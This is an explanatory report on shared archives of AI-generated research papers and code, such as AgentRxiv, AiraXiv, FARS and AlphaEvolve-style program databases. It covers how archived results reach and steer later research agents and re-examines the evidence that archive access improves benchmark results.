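# Shared archives of AI-generated research and how they shape later automated research

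## What is a shared archive of AI-generated research?

A shared archive of AI-generated research is a store of papers, code and results that AI systems have produced and that other AI systems can search and read. Some are websites much like preprint servers, where scientists post papers before a journal has reviewed them. Others are little more than a folder inside one program. All of them are recent. Attempts to automate discovery go back to the 1970s, but language-model systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper first appeared in 2024.

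The field is still small enough for a rough count. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) lists 139 public code repositories and 101 papers on AI research systems as of 10 June 2026. There are fewer working systems than repositories, because the repository count includes benchmarks, software libraries and code that accompanies papers.

A system that reads earlier results in a shared archive may choose its next experiment differently. It may reuse a method that was reported to work or skip one that was reported to fail, and if the earlier result was wrong, either choice may be a mistake.

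### From question to paper

A research agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out research steps such as reading, coding, experimenting and writing. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a given text, which enables it to answer questions and write code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if the system, rather than a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of the work. By this definition, a program that only generates hypotheses can be an agent, but a chatbot that a scientist steers question by question is not.

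*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) builds on Agent Laboratory, a system that divides research among several agents named after roles in a university research group. A person supplies a research direction, such as raising a model's score on a set of mathematics problems by changing how it reasons. The "PhD" agent searches arXiv, the large public preprint server, summarises the papers that seem relevant, and plans experiments with a "postdoc" agent. "Engineer" agents prepare the data, and a separate module writes a program, runs it, scores the outcome, repairs errors and tries again. The "professor" and "PhD" agents then write a report on the findings and revise it in response to a simulated peer review. A person can step in at set checkpoints or let the whole sequence run unattended. In lower case, "agent laboratory" is a general term for one or more research agents that work as a unit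 on a research direction.

A finished paper does not necessarily contain a finding, though. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a 2026 preprint, describes a test in which agents took on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The test covered only two cases, but one recurring fault was that the agents were bad at backing out of dead ends. A record of other agents' dead ends might conceivably help with that.

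### What a fresh start loses

Carrying out a project usually doesn't change the language model an agent runs on, because the model's internal numbers were fixed during training. What the agent learns along the way (the error messages, the settings that made no difference, the result that vanished on a second run) exists only as text in its working memory. That text is lost when the run ends unless something has saved it where a later run will look. Otherwise, the next agent starts with only what the model learned in training and whatever it can find in the published literature. It may well spend a night testing a trick that an earlier agent had already found doesn't work.

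Schmidgall and Moor criticize the research agents of the time, including their own Agent Laboratory, for producing isolated papers and not building on each other's findings. The agents could learn from human science, which they searched at the start of every project, but they had no way to accumulate their own results.

In this report, an archive is a lasting store of research outputs that later agents can search and read. A directory of old logs may last for years, but it doesn't influence later agents if their searches never reach it.

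### From a private notebook to a shared server

The idea of giving a research agent an archive of its own earlier work appeared in August 2024 with The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give the system a small working machine-learning experiment, and a language model proposes variations on it. For each idea, the model writes a plan and scores how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. The prompt for the next idea includes the earlier ideas and can include the review scores of completed ones. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and discards any idea too similar to existing work. A coding assistant runs up to five rounds of experiments on each remaining idea, the system writes a paper on it, and an automated reviewer grades the paper. The system adds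 the completed idea and its review to the archive and can then repeat the process. Each paper cost less than $15.

This was more like a notebook than a literature, because the same system wrote and read it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that the loop could "in principle" run indefinitely, building on its own discoveries as a scientific community does.

AgentRxiv followed in March 2025 and let separate agent laboratories share their research. They upload reports to a common server, which any of them can search during the literature review at the start of a project. Schmidgall and Moor found that laboratories with this access improved more on a mathematics benchmark than laboratories without it.

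### Kinds of archive

There are now enough archives that it helps to sort them by who writes them and who reads them, though a few projects fit two categories.

AgentRxiv is the clearest example of a server built for agents. Agents write the papers and are their main readers, while people set the research direction and can browse. A research group runs the web application on its own machines, so there is no single public AgentRxiv whose papers could be counted. A paper becomes available to the other laboratories as soon as an agent submits it. In Schmidgall and Moor's first experiment, a single laboratory wrote 40 papers, and its agents could read five earlier agent papers and five arXiv papers for each new project.

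Open servers for AI-written papers accept submissions from anyone and are meant for human readers as well as AI agents. The best documented is AiraXiv, which a group led from Westlake University in China first presented in 2025. People use it through a website and agents through a software interface, and both can submit, comment on and revise papers. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated screening that can reject a submission for harmful content. AI reviewers then score the paper, but a low score doesn't keep it off the server. The server also hosted a conference with a stricter rule: a human expert made the final decision. The conference accepted 42 of 114 submissions, including about 32% of the 82 AI-generated papers and half of the human-written ones.

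Several other sites have similar aims. The developers of aiXiv described it in 2025 as a place where people and agents could both submit and review papers. They have released code and a web address, but it is less clear whether a working service ever existed. The site ai-archive.io opened in autumn 2025 and pairs AI-generated papers with AI-generated reviews. clawXiv and the Journal of AI-generated Papers also accept machine-written work. It is uncertain how many of these sites still receive papers. Evidence of use is strongest for AiraXiv, which Pan and colleagues still described as publicly available in 2026.

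Other archives are internal to one system, whose agents write for one another. Outsiders see this work only if the developers publish it. The simplest case is the AI Scientist's 2024 archive, which stores completed ideas with their reviews. Lu and colleagues say the system can produce hundreds of papers in a week. Later projects such as Station and Agent alphaXiv gave whole communities of agents a shared literature.

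### One system's output in bulk

Some archives are created when a single developer publishes its system's output. The AI developer Analemma did this with FARS (Fully Automated Research System), keeping nearly everything the system produced. FARS began its public run on 12 February 2026 and worked for more than 417 hours, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a paper on tools for supervising such systems. In that time it wrote 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. According to *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the papers covered 67 topics within AI research, which grew out of nine that the developers had suggested.

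FARS screens research at the proposal stage. An agent searches the literature and drafts a proposal, other agents criticise it, and only a proposal that passes an automated assessment goes on to planning, experiments and writing. After repeated failures, however, the system takes its best draft so that it doesn't keep revising forever. If an experiment then tests its hypothesis clearly and the hypothesis fails, FARS can still write up the failure as a paper. Tang and colleagues kept weak papers and negative results in the collection, but people had to review and label a paper before it went to any outside venue.

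In FARS, as Tang and colleagues describe it, agents pass proposals, code, logs and results to each other through a shared workspace. The workspace serves as the memory of a single project, and projects run independently, so the agents mostly don't form a community that reads one another's work. The resulting collection of research may be more useful to those who use it later than it was to FARS.

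OpenAI was much more selective. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts contain the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. They are grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result cost about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

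OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the collection within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawal to a sign error in one proof, and reports that the company revised fourteen other texts and that the repository keeps a history of corrections and removals. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A later agent can rerun that check instead of trusting the prose, but the check doesn't show whether the result is new or worth having. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and concedes that some of the unformalized results may be faulty.

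The manuscripts do not seem to build on one another. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model. If OpenAI's account is right, the papers started as several hundred separate answers and became an archive only when the company put them where other people's agents could read them.

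### Where human and machine papers mix

arXiv is the largest archive that research agents read, though it was built for human scientists, who have posted preprints there since 1991. It lets authors use AI tools if they disclose any significant use and take responsibility for the content, but it doesn't accept an AI system as an author. A paper that an agent mostly wrote can therefore appear under a human name, and such papers can't be counted from the author lists. Agent Laboratory searches arXiv at the start of every project, and The AI Scientist searches a general index of academic papers. Later agents can find a machine-written paper on a public server through these ordinary searches, even if nobody meant to share it with them.

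### Guiding and pruning

A later agent can use archived results in two ways. Guiding means using them to choose what to try next, as when a cook reads in the family recipe book that browned butter improved the biscuits and tries it in a cake. Pruning means using them to decide what not to try, as when a driver hears from a neighbour that the bridge is closed and takes the other road without going to look.

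The AI Scientist already did both guiding and pruning. It guided new ideas by putting earlier ideas and their scores into the prompt, and it pruned an idea if the literature already contained something close to it. This is a mild form of pruning, since it rules out an idea because it has been done rather than because it failed. Pruning failed ideas requires a record of failures, which scientific publishing has never been good at keeping. FARS keeps such a record, and AiraXiv invites negative results so that others don't repeat the work. OpenAI published statistics on how many problems its model had attempted, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too, which number in the thousands by the company's own count.

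## How does an archived paper reach and steer a later agent?

An archived paper can steer a later agent only if the agent reads it before it has made all its decisions. AgentRxiv, the server through which agent laboratories share their reports, stores and indexes each paper, then ranks papers in response to an agent's query. The agent then reads papers from the results and plans its work. A paper can drop out at almost any of these steps.

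### From upload to search result

When a laboratory finishes a report, an agent uploads it. The server extracts the text and basic metadata and adds the paper to its database. To find papers on a given subject even when they use different words for it, Schmidgall and Moor use a SentenceTransformer, a type of language model that turns a text into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents the text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a paper about "checking an answer twice" should have an embedding close to that of a paper about "self-verification".

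During the next laboratory's literature review, an agent sends the server a search query. The server computes an embedding for the query too and compares it with the embedding of each stored paper. It does so by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and p is the paper's. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². If both embeddings are drawn as arrows from the same point, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The server ranks the papers by this number and returns the k highest, a method called top-k retrieval.

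Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the query was (1, 0), and the agent read the top two results from an archive of three papers, A, B and C. A's embedding is (0.98, 0.20), so the upper part of the formula is 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.98. Both arrows have a length of almost exactly 1, so the similarity is also 0.98. B scores 0.90 and C scores 0.71, so the agent reads A and B.

Then another laboratory uploads D, a lightly revised version of A.

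| Paper | Embedding | Similarity to query | Rank without D | Rank with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 | – | 2 |
| B | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |

B is as relevant as before, but the agent no longer sees it and instead reads two nearly identical papers, A and D. The ranking that Schmidgall and Moor describe scores each paper only by its similarity to the query, so D isn't marked down for resembling A. A search could mark down any paper that closely resembles one it has already picked, but it would then sometimes skip a relevant result.

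This could plausibly happen in AgentRxiv, because its agents write sequels. One laboratory produced Meta-Mirror Prompting and later Meta-Mirror Prompting 2, and it followed Progressive Confidence Cascade with an improved version called PCC+. All four are ways of prompting a language model to reason through a mathematics problem. A sequel helps an agent that wants the latest version, but if the original ranks just as high, the pair takes up two places in the search results.

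Cosine similarity also doesn't measure whether a paper is correct. A paper that reports a false result and a paper that corrects it cover the same topic, so their embeddings may be very close.

### From reading to planning

In AgentRxiv's single-laboratory experiment, agents reviewed five archive papers and five arXiv papers per project, so a few dozen machine-written reports got the same share of the reading list as all of arXiv. The limit of five archive papers stayed the same as the archive grew. By the fortieth project there were 39 earlier papers, so the agents could review only about one in eight, and the ranking mattered much more than at the start.

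The agents read papers before settling on an idea. In the original Agent Laboratory, a person supplied the research idea. Here the person supplied only a direction, and the agents came up with specific ideas in the planning phase, so the papers they had just read could affect which question they asked as well as how they tried to answer it.

An archived paper had little chance to steer a project after planning, because the agents couldn't change a plan once experiments were under way. Schmidgall and Moor list this among the system's failings. Agents couldn't use a paper that arrived mid-project until the next literature review. Projects took 1.36 hours on average, but the longest took almost twelve. When three laboratories worked in parallel, they sometimes tested overlapping ideas because none had yet seen the others' results.

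The work shows some signs that the archive steered it. Schmidgall and Moor found that agents adopted earlier methods without explicit instruction to do so. They combined or modified early techniques such as Dynamic Critical Chain Prompting to make a new one, Dual-Role Divergence Prompting. The influence is even plainer in the sequels, whose titles include the name of the earlier method.

Influence is harder to establish when a method has no named predecessor. The most accurate method from the single-laboratory experiment was Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, which has a model follow several lines of reasoning and combines the answers according to the model's confidence in each. The laboratory that developed it had read a paper on self-consistency, an older technique that also uses several lines of reasoning, and a finance benchmark study that is harder to connect to the result. The resemblance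 to self-consistency suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because the agents' language model had very likely been trained on text about the technique. Comparing laboratories with and without access to the archive is a better test, and those without it did worse.

### When an algorithm picks the parent

Some archives store programs instead of papers, and the agent doesn't have to search them. An algorithm picks a stored program as the "parent" of the next attempt, and a language model edits it. This steers later work more strongly than a reading list does, because an agent can ignore a paper it has read, but an edited program keeps most of what its parent does.

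MAP-Elites is a widely used method for running such an archive. Mouret and Clune introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), years before anyone combined it with language models. It looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution overall. The user first chooses features that distinguish the kinds. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better document-retrieval algorithms, the features are code length and how much a program differs from the others. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, and each cell holds at most one program, its "elite".

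*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a simple version of the loop, as used in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve:

1. Pick a program at random from the grid as the parent.
2. Have a language model modify it to produce a child.
3. Score the child and measure its features to find its cell.
4. Store the child if the cell is empty or if the child scores higher than the program already there. Otherwise, discard it.
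5. Return to the first step.

For example, a grid might have two cells, one for short programs and one for long ones. The long program scores 80 and the short one scores 60. A new long program that scores 78 is rejected because the current long program scores higher, even though 78 is far better than the short program's 60. A new short program that scores 65 replaces the 60. A plain list of the two highest scorers would have kept the 80 and the 78, both long, leaving the search no short program to work from.

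*GAE* (2026) gives a standard measure of such an archive's quality and diversity, the QD-score, which is the sum of the scores in all occupied cells. In the example it rises from 140 to 145. It can't fall as long as scores are never negative, because a program loses its place only to a better one.

The grid handles near-copies differently from AgentRxiv's search. If A, B and D were programs and D had nearly the same features as A, D would land in A's cell and either replace A or be discarded. B would keep its place either way. This protects B only if the user picks features that separate it from A. Otherwise, A and B also compete for one cell.

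A grid also needs a score that a computer can assign, and most research papers don't have one. AgentRxiv's papers were a partial exception, since they were all about raising accuracy on the same benchmark. But AgentRxiv's search didn't rank papers by accuracy, and people had to check the agents' reported figures by hand.

### The best entry or a different one

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of selection to large pieces of code. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores each new version. The system draws a parent program and some others, called "inspirations", from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The system applies the edits and runs the resulting child program. It adds the child and its results to the database if the child is promising, and then repeats the process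 with another draw.

In one illustration, a model is asked to improve an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier classifier (an inspiration) with an average score of 0.513 and the current one (the parent) with 0.624, and the model responds with a larger network and a different training method. The model starts from the parent, and the inspirations serve roughly the same purpose as the five archived papers in AgentRxiv. Small edits can add up over many rounds. In its work on faster matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve produced one heavily rewritten program through 15 successive changes.

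Deciding which entries to draw is hard. Always choosing the best program is called exploitation, and it makes sense if further refinement will improve the leader. But the leader may be close to the limit of its design, while a weaker program with a different design has plenty of room to improve. Choosing the weaker program is called exploration. *RankEvolve* states that always picking the best candidate would soon make a search stagnate.

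Novikov and colleagues call balancing the two a key challenge, but they say only that the database draws on MAP-Elites and on "island" models, in which groups of programs evolve mostly separately. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes the lack of further detail, so the concrete rules have to come from related systems.

The most straightforward selection method is a weighted random choice. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), the system exploits with probability 0.7, taking the best program in the current group, and explores with probability 0.3. If the draws are independent, the chance of exploring at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The system selects inspirations separately, five at a time, and always includes the current best program, even in exploratory rounds.

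*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) describes a search for ways to reduce a resource-intensive type of operation in quantum computing. The search is more likely to choose a program as a parent for new ones if its result is good, but less likely the more offspring it already has. A strong program is therefore used heavily for a while, then less often as the search turns to others.

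*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some direct evidence that variety helps. It compares two forms of MAP-Elites with a naive rule that admits a new program only if it beats the worst one in a fixed-size population. MAP-Elites was needed to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, and a variant that divides the feature space into irregular regions instead of a regular grid performed best. This ablation covers one system, on problems where a computer can score every answer. It gives reason to expect a similar benefit in paper archives, but doesn't test for one.

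Exploration also takes compute. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations to fill its niches with good solutions. That hardly matters if each evaluation takes a second, but Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. At that rate, testing weak but unusual programs leaves much less compute for improving the best one.

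Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure that mattered. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, and that showing the language model a mix of them leads to more varied proposals. If they are right, the other programs in the prompt matter as well as the choice of parent.

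Archives of this sort can make influence much easier to trace than AgentRxiv does. The database in *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark for geometry problems, stores each program with its parent, the prompt and the model's response. Readers can look up where a program came from instead of guessing from a title, although they still can't tell from the record which of the inspirations made a difference.

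The two kinds of archive overlap somewhat. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an algorithm picks the parent program, but the coding agent can also consult the database as it works. Each stored program comes with a summary and ideas for improving it, which makes the entries a little more like papers. Some systems also add failed attempts from their databases to the prompt, as *CUCo* (2026) does when optimising code that runs across several processors.

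### A memory that changes during the run

An agent in AgentRxiv consults the archive at the start of a project and then works from its plan. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, updates its agents' shared memory throughout a run. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) calls this memory a structured world model.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad research objective. In each cycle, the system launches up to ten tasks, in which agents either analyse the data or search the literature. Kosmos adds summaries of their outputs to the world model, then queries it to propose tasks for the next cycle. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves about 200 agent sessions, which together write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers on average. No single agent could keep all that in its working memory. At the end, the system writes three or four reports in which each statement cites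 the paper or code that supports it.

One run of Kosmos shows how an early result can direct later work. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, and its task was to find which chemical changes might explain why cooling had protected some of the mice from brain injury. An early analysis identified the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the process most affected. Kosmos then concentrated on nucleotides and found a pattern suggesting that the cooled brains were recycling old ones. A literature agent found that recycling is a known way of saving energy in the cold. Kosmos next tested whether the brains might be making new nucleotides from scratch, and ruled this out after finding no strong relationship in the data.

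The main finding closely matched an analysis that human researchers had done but not yet published. Mitchener and colleagues point out, however, that the dataset couldn't rule out new production, because it recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment and ruling that out would take measurements over time. This is a small example of pruning on insufficient evidence. If a memory stores "ruled out" without the reason, agents on later tasks have little reason to return to the question.

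The more accurate the summaries are, the more the next cycle can rely on the memory. In their main accuracy test, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three final reports, rather than the world model itself. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall. They judged 85.5% accurate among statements based on data analysis and 82.1% among those from the literature, but only 57.9% among those that interpreted the two together. Choosing the next task requires much the same kind of interpretation, so the least accurate type of statement may have the most influence on where a run goes.

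Academic groups who worked with Kosmos reported that the number of valuable findings grew with the number of cycles, up to 20, the most they tested. This fits the idea that the shared memory keeps Kosmos working toward its goal during a long run, but it is weak evidence for the memory's effect because Kosmos also does more analyses and reads more papers in a longer run.

### From archive to training data

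Archived research can also affect later agents more slowly, as training data. A developer collects records of agents at work and trains a new model on them. The model then brings whatever it learned to every project, without the agent having to search for anything.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an archive that the developers built to teach their models how researchers cooperate and compete. Records of agents working alone on isolated tasks don't show this, so the developers built a simulated research community and recorded what happened in it.

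Each simulated world has ten researcher agents with different personalities, specialisms and software tools. A public board lists about 1,500 open problems in fields such as numerical analysis and materials science. An agent can take on any problem, but doing so doesn't reserve it. To claim a solution, the agent submits an answer, the code that produced it and a paper. An automated conference checks the answer, and then a referee agent judges whether the paper derives it. If the paper doesn't, the submission fails even if the answer is correct. The first accepted paper closes the problem, and any other agents working on it are scooped.

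That rule pushes agents to hurry, while the referee gives them a reason to be careful. Other rules encourage them to work together. A solo paper of value *w* earns *w*, but a joint paper earns 2.2*w* in total, so two agents who split the credit equally get 1.1*w* each. With three agents, an equal share falls to about 0.73*w*, which is worth it only if sharing the work saves enough time. The agents can also pay each other for help, share code, and compete on about 870 tasks that involve improving an existing method. They post on a social network with simulated journalists, students and sceptics. A run ends when one researcher reaches a target for paper credit, method improvements, money or public attention. In another version, the whole team shares a single goal instead of competing.

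The developers exported records from 380 runs, 238 of which had finished, and kept about 35,000 records. These contain 730 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers' own work makes up only 338 million of those tokens. Another 341 million come from the simulated public's decisions about how to react to posts, and most of the rest come from notes that agents wrote to summarize long sessions.

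The records went into mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the simulated lab supplied roughly 0.04% of the approximately 1.9 trillion tokens used in that stage. That share is too small for the finished models' benchmark scores to show what the lab contributed. The records may have taught the models something about sharing work or racing for priority, but finding out would require comparing models trained with and without them.

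Another language model, Kimi K3, played every part in the simulation, from the researchers to the referee and the public. K2-Horizon could therefore learn from these records how Kimi K3 behaves when it acts as a research community, including any bad habits the referee let through. Archives that nobody designed as training data can also reach a model through training. K2-Horizon's general training data included scientific literature, and a developer who collects papers from public servers may pick up machine-written ones too.

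A paper's influence is much harder to undo once a model has trained on it. If an archive's operators withdraw a faulty paper, the next search won't return it. But a model that has already trained on the paper keeps whatever it learned, and its developers would usually have to train it further to change that. An agent running on the model also can't cite the paper, because it has no record of where the idea came from.

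## Do agents do better when they can read earlier agents' papers?

Agents with access to earlier findings did better than agents without it in most experiments that compared the two. However, only a few such experiments exist, often with a single run per condition, and some of the gains look smaller when examined closely. AgentRxiv is still the most direct test of an archive of papers.

### The AgentRxiv experiment

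Schmidgall and Moor gave an agent laboratory one research direction, improving accuracy on MATH-500 through reasoning and prompt engineering. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, which gpt-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had to solve. The agents couldn't retrain gpt-4o mini and could only change how a program asked it for answers, for instance by having it check its first attempt or solve a problem several times and combine the results. The agents ran on o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and wrote 40 papers one after another.

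With no special technique, gpt-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems. The standard technique of asking it to reason step by step raised this to about 71%, and the laboratory's earliest methods did no better. Meta-Mirror Prompting then reached 72.8%, Dual-Role Divergence Prompting 74.0%, and Simultaneous Divergence Averaging (SDA) 78.2%, the highest score of the run. SDA's gain over the original 70.2% was 8.0 percentage points. Schmidgall and Moor report the relative increase, 11.4%.

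They then repeated the procedure without the archive, so the agents could still search arXiv but couldn't read earlier agent papers. Their best accuracy reached 73.4% and 73.8%, with little improvement after about ten papers. The laboratory with an archive finished 4.4 points above the higher figure.

The comparison may have changed how much the agents read as well as whether they could read earlier agents' papers. With the archive, five of the ten papers on each project's reading list came from agents. If nothing replaced those five in the other arm, the agents there read half as many papers, which could explain part of the gap. A third arm with ten arXiv papers per project would have separated the two effects.

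Schmidgall and Moor ran three more single laboratories with archive access, which averaged 77.4%. That makes four runs with an archive, compared with one or two without, depending on whether 73.4% and 73.8% come from separate runs or from successive levels of the same one. Using the 77.4% average instead of the 78.2% run narrows the gap from 4.4 points to 3.6. The extra runs were reassuringly close to the original, but one or two runs are too few to show how often a laboratory without an archive would score as high by chance.

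### How much could be luck?

The agents tested their methods on the same 500 problems that supplied the final scores. This matters because a test of 500 problems is somewhat noisy. If a method would solve 75% of all problems of this kind, its score on a random set of 500 has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. A typical score would therefore be a point or two away from the method's true accuracy.

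Reporting only the best of many scores turns this noise into an upward bias. Suppose all 40 methods were equally good and their errors were independent. The highest score would on average be about 2.16 standard errors, or 4.2 points, above their true accuracy. If that accuracy were 74%, the best score would tend to be about 78%.

The bias affects the two comparisons differently:

| | Best reported score | After subtracting 4.2 points |
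|---|---|---|
| With the archive | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Without the archive | 73.8% | 69.6% |
| Gap between the two | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Gain over the 70.2% starting point, with the archive | 8.0 points | 3.8 points |

Picking the best method from multiple attempts inflates its score, but the starting point of 70.2% was a single measurement and got no such boost. Roughly half of the 8-point gain could therefore be luck. Both arms picked from a similar number of attempts, so the boost mostly cancels in a comparison between them.

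The figure of 4.2 points is probably too high for this experiment. All the methods faced the same problems, so an unusually easy set would have helped every one of them without changing which ranked first. The methods also weren't equally good. Schmidgall and Moor say that bugs made a large percentage of the experiments fail, with accuracy near zero, which leaves fewer than 40 methods that could realistically have ranked first. With 20, the bias would be about 3.6 points.

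The bias also doesn't cancel perfectly between the arms. An agent that reads the archive can build on a method that scored well. If that score was partly luck with these 500 problems, the new method may benefit from some of the same luck, because it is tested on the same problems. Agents without the archive had no earlier scores to select from. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Under the same assumptions as before, the best score of a 40-paper run would vary by only about 0.9 points from one run to the next, so noise in the test would rarely produce a difference as large as 4.4 points. The more serious uncertainty is how much the ideas happen to differ from one laboratory to another.

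### The winning method on other tests

If SDA's score on MATH-500 was luck, SDA shouldn't help on other benchmarks. Schmidgall and Moor tested it with gpt-4o mini on three more. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and from 74.9% to 81.6% on MedQA, which uses questions from US medical licensing exams. It also rose from 36.4% to 38.9% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, but that benchmark has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.5 points is within the noise. The gains on MMLU-Pro and MedQA are good evidence that SDA helps, because the agents hadn't chosen it for its results on those benchmarks.

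The benefit was smaller across a range of models. Schmidgall and Moor tested SDA on five, including gpt-4o mini, and averaged the results:

| Benchmark | Without SDA | With SDA | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.6% | 85.6% | +6.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.0% | 77.6% | +3.6 |
| MATH-500 | 82.3% | 83.3% | +1.0 |
| GPQA | 52.2% | 51.6% | −0.6 |

All five models improved on average, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. But the gain on MATH-500, the benchmark the agents had worked on for 40 papers, was only one point, and GPQA accuracy fell slightly. The MATH-500 gain may be small partly because stronger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve.

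The results for gpt-4o mini are also slightly inconsistent. Its separately reported scores on the four benchmarks imply an average gain of 6.2 points, but the five-model comparison gives 3.8. Most of the difference comes from the scores without SDA, which were higher in the five-model comparison. SDA also uses more computing than the baseline, because it generates several lines of reasoning instead of a single answer.

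These tests cover one method from the archive. There is no matching test of the best method from the laboratory without an archive, so the results don't show that reading the archive makes methods more general.

### Three laboratories, one archive

Schmidgall and Moor also ran three laboratories at once with a shared archive. Each laboratory wrote 40 papers, and the best method in those 120 papers scored 79.8%, compared with 78.2% for the original single laboratory.

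Unlike the earlier comparison, this one tests whether agents benefit from reading other laboratories' work, because the single laboratories already had an archive of their own papers. The three connected laboratories averaged 78.7%, and the three additional single ones averaged 77.4%. This 1.3-point difference is smaller than the standard error of one test, and it comes from only one group of connected laboratories. The best scores, 79.8% and 78.2%, are even harder to compare because the best of 120 attempts gets a larger boost from luck than the best of 40. Under the earlier assumptions, the extra boost is about 0.8 points, or half of the difference between them.

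The connected laboratories seemed to improve faster, but they probably didn't save much research effort. Schmidgall and Moor say that these laboratories reached 76.2% "after only seven papers", while the single laboratory needed 23. The seven papers seem to be per laboratory, because the results chart labels its axis for the number of papers only up to 30, although the three laboratories wrote 120 between them. Together, the three would have written about 21 papers to reach 76.2%, nearly as many as the single laboratory.

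Running laboratories in parallel therefore saved time. At each setup's average pace, the parallel laboratories' seven papers took about nine and a half hours, and the single laboratory's 23 took about 29 hours. Reaching 76.2% would have cost around $50 either way. The parallel laboratories continued past that point, and their complete experiment cost $279.6, compared with $92.0 for the single laboratory. Some of that money went on overlapping experiments. Schmidgall and Moor didn't test what one laboratory could do with 120 papers and the same budget, which would be a useful comparison.

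Much stronger models have since replaced both models in the experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4o mini (released in 2024) and o3-mini (early 2025). Methods like SDA try to make a model reason carefully when it doesn't by default, but many newer models already do. Schmidgall and Moor left reasoning models out of their transfer tests partly for this reason. It is hard to guess how the effect of the archive itself would change with stronger models. A more capable agent may need earlier papers less because it can come up with the same ideas alone, but it may also make better use of them.

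### Agents that share every result

A newer experiment uses stronger agents and includes a proper comparison with agents that don't share. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes nine agents that run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three "analysts" propose experiments and the other six carry them out. The agents divide into teams and regroup when progress stops. They share the best program found so far, a log of every experiment, lists of dead ends, and a forum where they criticise proposals before running them, but they don't write papers for each other.

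The system has a safeguard against the kind of luck that complicates AgentRxiv's results. If a new program beats the current best by more than twice the normal variation between runs, it becomes the new best. If it wins by less, an agent runs it again with a different random seed, and it has to win both times. Gao and colleagues added this rule because every agent builds on the current best program, so a program that won by luck would distort every later comparison.

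To find out what sharing contributes, they ran a version in which each agent worked alone and could see only its own results. In another version, agents still shared the best program, log and lists of dead ends but couldn't comment on each other's work. That version is the closest of their tests to an archive, where agents read what others have done but don't discuss it. Three of the four tasks are biomedical and involve predicting whether a drug blocks hERG (a channel that helps control the heartbeat), which cells communicate with each other, and how strongly a drug binds to proteins in the blood. The fourth is to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes.

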